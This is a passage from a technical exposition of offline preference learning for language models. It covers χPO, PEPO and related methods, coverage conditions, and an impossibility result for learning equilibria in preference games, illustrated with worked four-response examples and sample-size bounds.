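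The method in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. The term z made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues tried replacing it with its fourth root, and tuned this choice together with the weight on log z. Five of the six χPO results use the fourth root, which has a weaker guarantee. DPO had neither of these settings to tune.

### Later work

χPO's guarantee requires data from the reference policy, but many developers train on public datasets. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove this requirement with a method called PEPO. It splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. It then puts the policies on a common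 scale and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value that any of them assigns. A response that one policy overrates by accident is unlikely to do well under all of them.

They trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each beat its own starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, using the best epoch for each method.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
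| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's guarantee depends on single-policy coverage, and the developer doesn't need to know the coefficient. But the proof treats every response separately, so its bound on the data needed grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is far too large for written text. Even for the example with four responses and a 5% chance of error, the proof requires 21 policies, whereas two or three worked best in the experiments. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee that holds both for general models and for data from an unknown source.

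Wrong labels are another problem. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces χPO's logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference and the label. One wrong label can increase the logarithmic loss by any amount, but the squared loss by at most 1. The change also helps with privacy. To hide individual answers, a developer can flip each label at random with a known probability q, which multiplies the error from limited data by 1/(1 − 2q). If q is 25%, the error doubles, and it takes four times as many comparisons to compensate.

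If an unknown fraction α of the labels is corrupted arbitrarily, the bound gains a term proportional to √α, which more data cannot remove. This term is larger if the corruption happens after the random flipping. Either way, the guarantee still requires the data to cover only the target policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee from a χ² penalty when labellers also rate the responses.

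Better algorithms can't remove the dependence on the target's own coverage. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from a fixed set of n comparisons and never asks for new ones. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and policies that depend on d known features of each response. Their coverage coefficient, C, compares how much these features vary under the target policy and under the policy that generated the data. In the worst case, the KL divergence between the target and the learned policy is at least of order C/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller, so the C/n bound applies once n exceeds about Cd². Earlier results had established how much data a learner needs before it can make any progress, but not how quickly the error falls after that.

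## Why is covering the equilibrium policy not enough?

When responses have scores, a fixed set of comparisons only has to cover one good policy. The matching condition in the preference game is that the data cover an equilibrium policy. Huang and colleagues prove that this condition is too weak by constructing a case in which the data cover such a policy well, yet no algorithm can reliably get close to equilibrium, however many comparisons it has.

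### The theorem

There are two preference models, P₁ and P₂, and a reference policy for which both of these statements hold:

- Under each model, some equilibrium policy has a worst-case coverage coefficient of at most 2.
- For every number of comparisons n, and every algorithm that turns n comparisons into a policy, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 under P₁ or under P₂.

The gap is on the margin scale, so a gap of 1/8 means that some opponent wins 53% of the time.

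These conditions favor the developer. A coefficient of 2 is very low for a policy that always gives the same response, because it means this response makes up half the data. The developer also knows both preference models in full and only has to work out which one is true. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from having too many possible models, and more computing power or a better training method can't remove it.

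### Two games that produce the same data

The proof uses one prompt with four possible responses, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The reference policy gives *a* and *b* half the time each, and never gives *c* or *d*. Under both preference models, *a*, *b* and *c* all tie with one another, so judges split evenly on any two of them. The models differ only in how *d* compares with the rest:

| Comparison | Game 1 | Game 2 |
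|---|---|---|
| *a* against *d* | Tie | *d* always wins |
| *b* against *d* | *d* always wins | Tie |
| *c* against *d* | *c* always wins | *d* always wins |

In game 1, a policy that always answers *a* ties with every opponent, so it is an equilibrium policy. In game 2, the same is true of a policy that always answers *b*. Each of these responses makes up half the data, so both policies have a coefficient of 2.

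But the developer cannot tell which game is real. The data never contain *d*. They only compare *a* with *b*, or one of them with itself, and the judges are evenly split on these comparisons in both games. The labels are therefore as random as coin tosses, and no number of them gives any information about *d*. An opponent that answers *d* wins every time if the developer chooses *a* and game 2 is real, or chooses *b* and game 1 is real.

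Statisticians call this a two-point argument. It requires two possible worlds that produce the same data, with no single decision that works well in both. To complete it, we have to check that no mixture of the four responses is safe in both games.

### The best possible hedge

Let π(a) be the probability that a policy answers *a*, and so on. In game 1, only two opponents can beat the policy. One always answers *c*, and its margin is π(d), because *c* beats *d* and ties with everything else. The other always answers *d*, and its margin is π(b) − π(c). In game 2, only *d* can beat the policy, by π(a) + π(c). The duality gap is twice the largest losing margin, so the two gaps are

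G₁ = 2 · max{π(d), π(b) − π(c)} and G₂ = 2 · [π(a) + π(c)].

Twice the larger of two numbers is at least their sum, so G₁ is at least π(d) + π(b) − π(c). Adding G₂ gives

G₁ + G₂ ≥ π(d) + π(b) − π(c) + 2π(a) + 2π(c) = 1 + π(a) ≥ 1.

Every policy therefore has a gap of at least 1/2 in one of the games. The same bound holds for the expected gap of an algorithm that chooses its policy based on the dataset or at random. Each dataset is equally likely in both games, so the algorithm's expected gaps also add up to at least 1.

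A developer can reach this limit by answering *b* half the time and *c* and *d* a quarter of the time each. In game 1, an opponent that answers *d* beats *b*, loses to *c* and ties with *d*, so it wins 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the time. An opponent that answers *c* beats *d* and ties with the rest, so it also wins 62.5% of the time. In game 2, an opponent that answers *d* beats *c* and ties with the rest, so it wins 62.5% of the time too. The gap is 1/2 in both games.

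| Policy | Strongest opponent wins, game 1 | Strongest opponent wins, game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 50% | 100% |
| Always *b* | 100% | 50% |
| Always *c* | 50% | 100% |
| Always *d* | 100% | 50% |
| *a* and *b* half the time each | 75% | 75% |
| *b* two-thirds, *c* one-third | 67% | 67% |
| *b* half, *c* and *d* a quarter each | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The best hedge includes *d*, which never appears in the data. A developer who uses only the two responses in the data can do no better than giving each one half the time, and an opponent then wins 75% of comparisons in either game.

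### Where the figure of 1/8 comes from

The exact limit in this example is 1/2, four times the figure in the theorem. Huang and colleagues use a looser argument, which shows only that the two gaps add up to at least 1/2. In fact, at least one of the gaps is always 1/2 or more. If π(a) + π(c) is at least 1/4, then G₂ is at least 1/2. Otherwise, π(b) + π(d) is above 3/4 and π(c) is below 1/4, so π(d) and π(b) − π(c) add up to more than 1/2. The larger of these two is then above 1/4, so G₁ is above 1/2.

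They then apply the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a general tool for two worlds whose data may differ slightly. It replaces the sum of 1/2 with

1/2 · 1/2 · e^(−n · KL),

where KL is the divergence between the distributions of a single comparison in the two games. Here that divergence is zero, so the expected gaps add up to at least 1/4, and the larger is at least 1/8. The inequality's extra factor of 1/2 is unnecessary when the data are exactly alike.

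The published proof has two small errors, which do not affect the result. It sets the threshold in the first case at 1/2 instead of 1/4, which leaves out some policies. It also sets every margin against *a*, *b* or *c* to zero, including those of *d*, which contradicts the definitions that follow. Only the margins among *a*, *b* and *c* should be zero.

### What the example depends on

The example needs response *c*. With only *a*, *b* and *d*, a policy that always answers *d* would never lose in either game, but *c* makes that policy unsafe because it beats *d* in game 1. The example still works without *a*. Suppose the reference policy answers *b* half the time and *c* half the time. It is then an equilibrium policy in game 1, with a coefficient of 1. Always answering *b* is an equilibrium policy in game 2, with a coefficient of 2. The limit is still 1/2 because the best hedge never used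 *a*.

The size of the gap depends on how strongly judges feel about *d*. If they chose the winner in each decisive comparison 70% of the time instead of always, every margin and the limit would shrink to 0.4 of their original values. The best hedge would then lose to some opponent 55% of the time.

The result holds for any number of comparisons only if *d* never appears, whereas a language model gives every text some probability. A large gap can remain even so. Suppose the reference policy gives *d* once in a million responses. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, and there is a 98% chance that none of them is *d*. In that case the developer again cannot tell the two games apart from the data, so the expected gap is still at least 0.49 in one of them. A larger dataset would make *d* likely to appear, but if *d* is a long text with a probability such as e^(−50), no feasible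 dataset would be large enough.

### Why scores rule this out

These two games couldn't occur if preferences came from scores. If *a* and *b* tie, they have the same score, so *d* must beat both or neither. If it beats neither, both are safe against *d*. If it beats both, the data don't cover a best policy, so the guarantee for scores doesn't apply. But in these two games, *a* and *b* look identical in the data and do very differently against *d*.

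The problem in the theorem arises from dropping the scores, not from asking for a policy that no opponent can beat. The duality gap is a stricter standard than a score guarantee, because it compares the trained policy with every possible opponent instead of with a policy that the data cover. But when scores exist and the data cover a best policy, the score guarantee also limits the duality gap. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that a policy's average score is ε below the highest score of any response. The policy's strongest opponent always gives the top-scored response. Its margin over a response that scores z points less is 2σ(z) − 1, which is at most z/2. Averaged over the policy's responses, this margin is at most ε/2, so the duality gap is at most ε.

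Pessimism cannot distinguish *a* from *b* either, because the data compares neither with *d*, so both get the same penalty. With scores, the developer could avoid the other responses that lacked data. In the game, the missing data is about how the target policy itself performs against *d*, and the developer cannot stop an opponent from using *d*.

### The earlier games

Research on games had already reached a similar result before anyone applied it to language models. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, study games in which two players choose actions over several steps. Their hardness proof needs only one step and two actions per player. The table shows what the first player receives from the second:

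| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The two games differ only in the bottom-left payoff. If it is 0, the second player always does better with Left, and the first player's best reply is Top. If it is 1, the first player always does better with Bottom, and the second player's best reply is Right. The data contain only the other three action pairs, in equal numbers, so the equilibrium pair makes up a third of the data in both games. But without data on the bottom-left pair, the developer cannot tell the games apart. Whatever policy the developer chooses, its duality gap is at least 0.25 in one of them, on payoffs that run from 0 to 1.

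Cui and Du look beyond this pair of games to all games and datasets in which the data cover every pair where one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other departs from it, with at most one exception. They prove that for any algorithm, some game and dataset of this kind leave a gap of at least 0.25, however large the dataset is. A single missing pair can therefore be enough to keep an algorithm from finding the equilibrium.

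Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, using two games with three actions per player and payoffs from −1 to 1. In one game, a player's second action beats the opponent's first and third, and in the other, the third action beats the opponent's first and second. The data cover only the cases where both players choose their second action or both choose their third, and the payoff in these cases is zero in both games. For any pair of policies, the gaps in the two games add up to at least 2, so one of them is at least 1.

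Neither result settles the question for human preferences. Huang and colleagues point out that Cui and Du's games lack the symmetry of a preference game. In a symmetric game on the same scale, each player's expected payoff at equilibrium would be 0.5, but the payoffs at Cui and Du's two equilibria are 0.25 and 0.75.

How the data are generated matters just as much. In the standard set-up, the reference policy generates both responses in each comparison independently. If it sometimes produced each of Top, Bottom, Left and Right, it would also sometimes pair Bottom with Left, and the developer would learn the missing payoff.

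The games of Zhong and colleagues make this clearer, because changing one payoff in each would make them symmetric without reducing the gaps. But their data would then only compare a response with itself, which is a tie by definition. If a policy gave the second and third responses half the time each, half the comparisons would be between the two, and the winner would reveal which game it was. Hiding one pair of common responses is therefore not enough in a preference game with independent draws. Huang and colleagues instead use a response that never appears.

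### An equilibrium depends on what could beat it

To know that a policy is an equilibrium policy, a developer has to know how it does against every alternative. Data that cover only the policy's own responses leave out those alternatives. In the first example game from Zhong and colleagues, each player has three actions, and both choose their second at equilibrium. If the data contain the five pairs in which at least one player chooses the second action, the developer can see that neither player gains by switching, whatever the other four payoffs are. The five pairs include every way for one player to depart from the equilibrium. This condition is called unilateral coverage, and it is enough to learn an equilibrium.

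The same problem affects a learner that imitates experts. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) describes a game in which recordings of equilibrium play never reach a certain situation, because one of the two experts always avoids it. By making a move the experts never make, an opponent can take the learner into that situation, where the recordings don't help. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) likewise states that data covering only equilibrium policies allow no guarantee when several agents learn from human comparisons.

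A developer also can't easily check in advance whether the data are good enough. Chen and Zhang (2026) object in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* that unilateral coverage is circular as a practical test, since a developer has to know the equilibrium to judge whether the data suffice to find it. Coverage of the equilibrium policy alone has the same problem. In the four-response example, the developer can be certain that the data cover an equilibrium policy without knowing which policy it is.

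Even when every response appears in the data, an error on one pair can do a lot of damage. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) studies a developer who leaves the language model unchanged and uses a fixed, imperfect preference model to choose among its responses. Suppose there are 100 equally likely responses, and the preference model predicts that the first beats each of the others 60% of the time and that the others all tie with one another. It is right about every pair except the first and second responses. The true rate at which the first beats the second could be either 80% or 40%.

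The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.3 percentage points, because only one of the 4,950 pairs is wrong. But the safe choice is the first response in one world and the second response in the other. The best hedge is to give the first response half the time and any of the 98 responses other than these two the rest of the time. The strongest opponent then wins 55% of comparisons in either world.

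Hosseini and colleagues construct games in which the duality gap, on the probability scale, is at least εC/(2√2), where ε is the typical error and C is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. With scores, the best achievable error is proportional to ε√C(π*), where π* is the target policy. The game is more sensitive because, in their example, each response makes up a hundredth of the data, while each ordered pair makes up only a ten-thousandth. They also conclude that a game requires coverage of all policies. The example doesn't establish this by itself, because its reference policy gives every response equally often, so a policy that always gives the first response already has the largest possible coefficient, 100.

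### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that covering an equilibrium policy is not enough in the worst case, but a particular dataset may still contain all the necessary information. If both preference models agreed that *a* never loses to *d*, for instance, always answering *a* would be safe even without data on *d*. A developer may have good reason to believe something like this, because a preference model trained on many prompts may correctly predict that judges reject gibberish, even if the data for the current prompt contain none. The danger comes from unseen responses that judges might like and that the preference model cannot reliably compare with the rest.

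A developer can also settle for a policy that is hard to beat within a limited set of opponents. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) restricts both players to responses that the reference policy can give, and applies the usual KL penalty. In the four-response example, this excludes *c* and *d*. The remaining responses tie, so the regularised equilibrium is the reference policy, which the developer already has. However, a rival who trained a different model could still answer *d* and beat this policy 75% of the time in either game. Zhang and colleagues also assume unilateral coverage for their guarantee.

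If the reference policy gives *d* once in a million responses, the penalty discourages opponents from using it but doesn't exclude it. Suppose game 2 is real and the developer always answers *a*. With win probabilities as payoffs and β = 0.05, the opponent's best reply gives *d* only about 2% of the time. With β = 0.01, it gives *d* almost every time. Whether the penalty protects the developer from a rare response therefore depends on both β and the logarithm of that response's probability under the reference policy.

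More data would help in the example only if it were of a different kind. Stronger coverage conditions require the dataset to include the responses that might beat the target policy. Cui and Du prove that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is always enough. But they note that some coverage conditions are neither weaker nor stronger than others, so a condition that can't be ranked against unilateral coverage might also be enough.

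A developer who can ask for new comparisons could find out which game is real with a single comparison of *c* and *d*, because a judge always prefers *c* in game 1 and *d* in game 2. But the developer would have to know to ask about *d*, and nothing in the original data indicates that.

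## What data are enough to learn an equilibrium?

Data that cover only an equilibrium policy are not enough to learn it, because they may contain nothing about the responses that could beat it. Cui and Du prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient, which means that the data compare the target policy with every possible opponent. Later work relaxes this requirement by covering only the strongest opponents, or by penalising opponents for moving away from the reference policy.

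### Covering every opponent

Cui and Du measure unilateral coverage by pairing an equilibrium policy π* with an arbitrary opponent. Their coefficient is the largest factor by which any pair of responses is more common in such a match than in the data. If the reference policy draws both responses in each comparison independently, the coefficient is

C_uni = max over y and y' of [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] · [1/π_ref(y')].

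The last factor is 1/π_ref(y') because the opponent might always answer y'. If there are several equilibrium policies, the smallest of their coefficients applies.

In the running example, the equilibrium policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. If the reference policy chooses each response a third of the time, C_uni is 12/7 × 3, or about 5.1. If it chooses C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, C_uni rises to about 5,700. This higher value comes from pairing C with itself, which is a tie by definition and needs no data. Without such self-pairs, C_uni would be about 115, so the coefficient can exaggerate how much data a preference game needs.

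Unilateral coverage is still a severe condition. The opponent might always give the rarest response, so C_uni is at least one over that response's probability. No policy can have a larger coefficient, so in a preference game with independent draws, unilateral coverage implies all-policy coverage.

Cui and Du's algorithm applies pessimism to pairs of responses. For a single prompt, it estimates each pair's margin from the data and subtracts an amount b(y, y') that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the pair appears. It then picks the policy π̂ whose worst lowered margin is highest. Let ℓ_low be the lowered margin, and suppose it never exceeds the true one. For any opponent π',

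ℓ(π̂, π') ≥ ℓ_low(π̂, π') ≥ min_π'' ℓ_low(π*, π'') ≥ −max_π'' 2b(π*, π'').

The middle step holds because no policy has a better worst case than π̂. The last step holds because π* never loses on average and pessimism lowers a margin by at most 2b. The right-hand side contains only comparisons that involve π*, so the data need to cover only those.

With S prompts and k responses to each, the duality gap is at most of order √(C_uni · S · k²/n), up to logarithmic factors. Cui and Du leave open whether the factor of k² is necessary. If every combination of a prompt and a pair of responses makes up at least a fraction p of the data, they prove a bound of order √(1/(np)) without that factor.

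Pessimism can't replace missing data. In the four-response game, even the best hedge loses to some opponent 62.5% of the time. Unilateral coverage is therefore still a standard assumption. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adopts a version of it for policies that act on limited information.

### How Iterative χPO works

After their impossibility proof, Huang and colleagues present Iterative χPO, an algorithm that can succeed without unilateral coverage. It combines self-play with the χ² penalty from χPO and is designed to find the ordinary equilibrium in four steps.

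1. Fit a preference model ℓ̂ to the comparisons by minimising the average of (ℓ(y_w, y_l) − 1)², where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The model must satisfy ℓ(y, y') = −ℓ(y', y), so it cannot simply predict 1 for every pair. If y beats y' 70% of the time, the loss is lowest at ℓ(y, y') = 0.4, which is the true margin.
2. Draw m further pairs of responses from the reference policy. Nobody has to label these pairs.
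3. Run T rounds of self-play, starting from the reference policy. In round t, draw an opponent's response y_t from the current policy π_t for each prompt, and score every response y by r(y) = ℓ̂(y, y_t). Then fit the next policy to these scores by regression on the unlabelled pairs.
4. Return the equal mixture of the T policies.

The regression in the third step works much like DPO's formula, which recovers scores from a policy's own probabilities. Let z(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) and h_π(y) = z(y) + log z(y), the quantity that χPO uses in place of log z(y). With step size s, the regression looks for a policy π such that, for each pair,

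(β + 1/s) · [h_π(y) − h_π(y')] − (1/s) · [h_π_t(y) − h_π_t(y')] = r(y) − r(y').

If the fit is perfect, the new policy maximises its average score minus separate penalties for distance from the reference policy and from π_t. Rearranging the equation shows that, for each pair, the new difference in h is the old one plus s times the difference in scores, all divided by 1 + sβ. That division pulls the policy back towards the reference in every round.

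Each round needs only ordinary regression, but the theory requires many rounds. Huang and colleagues set T = mn/(nV² + m), where V bounds the size of the left side of the equation above. With plenty of unlabelled pairs, T is close to n, and β and s both equal 1/√T. For 10,000 comparisons, this means about 10,000 rounds with β = 0.01 and a final mixture of 10,000 policies. The self-play experiments on language models typically ran three rounds and kept one policy.

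### What Iterative χPO guarantees

The theorem assumes that the developer's set of preference models contains the true one, and that the set of policies contains the exact solution of each round. With high probability, the duality gap is then at most a constant times

shortfall(C) + C · [V · log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||L|/δ)/√n],

for whichever C ≥ 1 makes this smallest. Here |Π| and |L| are the numbers of candidate policies and preference models, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The shortfall compares the strongest opponent of the trained policy with the strongest opponent whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. If some covered opponent does almost as well as the strongest one, the shortfall is small.

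This condition is called local coverage. The developer doesn't know in advance which policy training will produce, so a safe version requires the data to cover a near-best reply to each policy.

A simplified proof shows where the bound comes from. Suppose that there is one prompt and that self-play finds the exact equilibrium π̂ of the learned game with a χ² penalty on both players. Let C(π) be the average coverage coefficient, so that the χ² divergence is (C(π) − 1)/2. No opponent π gains in the learned game, so

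ℓ̂(π, π̂) ≤ (β/2) · [C(π) − C(π̂)].

Let ε be the preference model's typical (root-mean-square) error on pairs from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error when π meets π̂ is at most ε√(C(π) · C(π̂)). This is no more than (β/2) · C(π̂) + (ε²/2β) · C(π). Adding the error to the first bound cancels C(π̂) and leaves

ℓ(π, π̂) ≤ ½ · (β + ε²/β) · C(π).

With β = ε, no opponent π beats π̂ by more than ε · C(π). As in the proof for χPO, the bound no longer depends on the trained policy's own coverage. The best β in this argument also doesn't depend on any coverage coefficient, unlike χPO's ideal β.

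Suppose we add a gibberish response, G, to the running example, and it loses to A, B and C every time. The reference policy gives G once in a million responses and splits the rest evenly among the others. C_uni is then about 1.7 million. But local coverage is excellent, because every policy has a best reply among A, B and C, and a policy that always gives that reply has a coefficient of only 3.

The preference model's training data may not include G, and the model might wrongly predict that G beats everything. With a χ² penalty and β = 0.05 on the margin scale, the equilibrium policy of the learned game still produces G fewer than 20 times in a million, compared with 99.8% of the time under a KL penalty of the same weight. Huang and colleagues' experiment tests only the version of χPO for scores, so we don't know how well the iterative version works on a real language model.

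### Does this contradict Cui and Du?

Local coverage is weaker than unilateral coverage. If C_uni is finite, the data cover every opponent to some degree, so the shortfall is zero for a large enough C. Yet Cui and Du prove that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is always enough.

The two results are consistent because Cui and Du's proof relaxes coverage without regard to the payoffs. It allows one pair to be missing from the data in any game, and in at least one game the outcome depends on that pair. Local coverage depends on the preferences as well as the data, because a response may be missing only if a covered response would do almost as well against the trained policy.

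Cui and Du's two games fail this test. Their data lack the pair Bottom and Left, which pays the first player 1 in one game and 0 in the other. In the game where it pays 1, the first player's best reply to Left is Bottom, while the covered reply, Top, pays only 0.25. In the game where it pays 0, the second player's best reply to Bottom is Left, which again produces the missing pair. The four-response game also fails, because the winning reply is *d*.

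A developer can't check the weaker condition from the data, because the dataset lacks the comparisons that would show whether G is harmless gibberish or an excellent unusual answer. Huang and colleagues also leave open what the weakest sufficient condition is for a particular game.

### How much data does local coverage require?

If the data cover every policy with a coefficient of at most C, the shortfall is zero and the theorem's bound is of order C/√n. Reaching a gap of g then takes about C²/g² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues give the figure as C/g² in their discussion of the theorem, but this does not follow from the bound.

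The smaller figure can't be right in general. The earlier game with 100 equally likely responses, where the first beats the second either 80% or 40% of the time, gives a counterexample when enlarged to k responses. If the data contain no comparison of those two, every policy still has a gap of at least 0.2 in one of the two cases. No policy has a coefficient above k, but that pair makes up only 2/k² of the comparisons.

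With 10,000 responses and a target gap of 0.1, C/g² is a million comparisons, and there is a 98% chance that none of them includes the decisive pair. With enough responses, multiplying C/g² by any constant or logarithmic factor would still give too few comparisons. The number needed grows with the square of the number of responses because a game requires information about pairs, and the chance of drawing a particular pair is the product of two small probabilities.

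### Regularised games with pessimism

Other offline results concern the regularised equilibrium, in which each player is penalised by β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such guarantee for general preferences. Its method finds the preference model that best fits the comparisons and keeps it, along with every other model whose predictions on the data are close to its own. The method then chooses the policy with the best worst case over these models and all opponents.

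Let |P| be the number of candidate preference models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's penalised payoff against its strongest opponent falls short of a tie by at most

4 · √(2 log(|P|/δ)) · √(C/n).

The coefficient C resembles unilateral coverage because it pairs the target with every opponent. But instead of ratios of probabilities, it measures how far a candidate preference model can differ from the fitted one when the target meets some opponent, relative to how far the two models differ on the data. If all the candidates agree that gibberish loses, gibberish adds nothing to C, even if the data contain none. In the four-response game, with all four responses allowed, C would be infinite because the two candidates agree on the data but disagree about *d*.

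If C and log(|P|/δ) are both 10, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 takes about 1.3 million comparisons. The method is also hard to run because it has to search over every plausible preference model as well as every opponent.

### Faster learning without pessimism

Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Pessimism*, drop the pessimism and improve the rate. Their method fits one preference model by least squares and computes the regularised equilibrium of the learned game. Under unilateral coverage, the penalised duality gap is at most of order

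(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log(|G|/δ)/n,

where |G| is the number of candidate preference models and payoffs run from −1 to 1. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the bound tenfold, while a bound of order 1/√n would need a hundred times as much data.

The proof first shows that small errors in the preference model move the equilibrium only slightly. In a preference game, this follows from the argument that proved the regularised equilibrium unique. Applied to the true regularised equilibrium π* and the learned one π̂, the same steps give

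β · [KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂)] = ℓ̂(π̂, π*) − ℓ(π̂, π*).

The right side contains only errors on comparisons with π*, because errors on comparisons between two other policies have cancelled. This is why unilateral coverage is enough.

Let u be the largest error in any response's margin against π*, and let d be the sum over responses of |π̂(y) − π*(y)|. The right side is at most u · d, because π* ties with itself under both preference models. Pinsker's inequality implies that the two divergences add up to at least d². So βd² ≤ ud, and d is at most u/β.

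The next step is to bound the loss caused by this movement. Near a regularised equilibrium, a small change in policy causes a loss roughly proportional to the square of its size, much as a small step from a hilltop hardly changes your height. Zhang and colleagues obtain a gap of at most (2/β + 10/β³) · u². With least squares, the average squared error on the data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and unilateral coverage limits u² to about C_uni times that error.

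The dependence on β offsets much of the gain. For β = 0.1, the factor in front of u² is about 10,000. If the remaining constants were equal, this bound would be smaller than a bound of √(C_uni/n) only when n exceeded about 100 million times C_uni. For β = 1, the threshold would be 144 times C_uni.

Zhang and colleagues also use self-play instead of computing the exact equilibrium. With step sizes of 2/(β(t + 2)), the last iterate has the same guarantee plus an error of at most 24/(β√(T + 1)) after T steps. For β = 0.1, guaranteeing that this error is at most 0.1 takes about 5.8 million steps.

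*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to games with several steps. The method works backwards from the last step, at each one fitting the value of each pair of actions and solving a regularised game. It keeps the 1/n rate under unilateral coverage, and a self-play version adds an error of order 1/√T.

Chen and Zhang study games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. They obtain a 1/n rate for a regularised Nash equilibrium, but computing one is often intractable in such games. They also give a practical method for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate and no player would gain by opting out in advance. The method's error is of order 1/√n + 1/T.

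*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) replaces the unknown equilibrium in the coverage condition with the known reference policy. The data must cover the reference policy paired with every possible departure by one player. A developer can therefore estimate the coverage coefficient without knowing the equilibrium. In a preference game with data from the reference policy, however, the coefficient is one over the probability of the rarest response, which is still enormous for written text. With m players and rewards from 0 to 1, the bound also includes a factor of e^(m/β), which is about 485 million for two players and β = 0.1.

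### Why the impossibility result still stands

None of these regularised results shows that covering an ordinary equilibrium policy is enough. They apply only to responses that the reference policy can give, which excludes *c* and *d* from the four-response game. They also concern a different equilibrium, in which the regulariser penalises an opponent for using responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Most also assume some form of unilateral coverage.

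The 1/n rate also holds only for a fixed β. Suppose every response that matters has a reference probability of at least p. An opponent's penalty is then at most β · log(1/p), so a policy with a small penalised gap can lose to an unpenalised opponent by about that much more. To limit this loss to g, the developer has to set β to about g/log(1/p). Under Zhang and colleagues' bound, the developer then needs on the order of C_uni · log³(1/p)/g⁴ comparisons. A method that learns the ordinary equilibrium with error of order 1/√n needs data in proportion to 1/g², which is less when g is small.

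### What the greedy-sampling theorem assumes

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that their offline method achieves a 1/n rate with only single-policy coverage. As stated, this seems to conflict with the impossibility proof. Their method, which is close to that of Zhang and colleagues, fits a preference model by maximum likelihood and returns the regularised equilibrium without using pessimism.

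The single policy in their theorem for general preferences is the reference policy, not the equilibrium policy. The coefficient compares how often two independent draws from the reference policy produce each pair with how often the data contain it. If the reference policy generated the data, this coefficient is 1, and the assumption costs almost nothing. (The formal definition uses the frequencies in the dataset itself. Read literally, it makes the coefficient infinite whenever a possible response is missing, as nearly all texts would be.)

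The cost appears elsewhere in the theorem. Guaranteeing a penalised shortfall of at most g requires

n ≥ (8/β) · [e^(2/β) + (4/β²) · e^(8/β)] · C · log(N/δ)/g

comparisons, where C is the reference policy's coefficient and N is the number of candidate preference models. With β = 1, C = 1, log(N/δ) = 10 and g = 0.1, this is 9.5 million. But such a strong penalty leaves little for training to do. In the running example with an even reference policy, the regularised equilibrium gives A 35% of the time, B 30% and C 35%, compared with 14%, 29% and 57% without a penalty. With β = 0.1, the requirement grows to about 10⁴¹ comparisons.

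A KL penalty stops every relevant policy from moving too far from the reference policy, so data from the reference policy cover all of them to some degree. Wu and colleagues rely on this instead of making the stronger assumption of unilateral coverage, and the exponential factors are a result of that choice.

### How large are the coefficients?

A bound that holds for every policy must cover a policy that always writes the same text, even if that text has a reference probability of e^(−50). The coefficient for that policy is about 5 × 10²¹.

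A KL penalty limits how much an opponent's best penalised reply can raise the probability of any response. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the increase is at most a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the opponent could raise the text with probability e^(−50) only to e^(−40), which is still negligible. With β = 0.01, the factor can be as large as e^100, and the bound stops restricting the opponent's use of this text once β falls to 1/50.

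| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio with a χ² penalty, 1 + 1/β | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Largest ratio with a KL penalty, e^(1/β) | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| The same for a pair of responses, e^(2/β) | 7.4 | 5 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
| Factor in the greedy-sampling theorem | 95,000 | 2 × 10³⁹ | 10³⁵⁵ |

These are worst cases, but the measurements Ye and colleagues report are also very large. They cite earlier work in which the average ratio between the trained and original models' probabilities exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. A coverage coefficient is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so one of these models has a coefficient of at least 10¹⁹⁸ relative to the other. Ye and colleagues conclude that their own coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings.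 A preference model that generalises well could keep it lower, because the coefficient depends on the candidate models' predictions.

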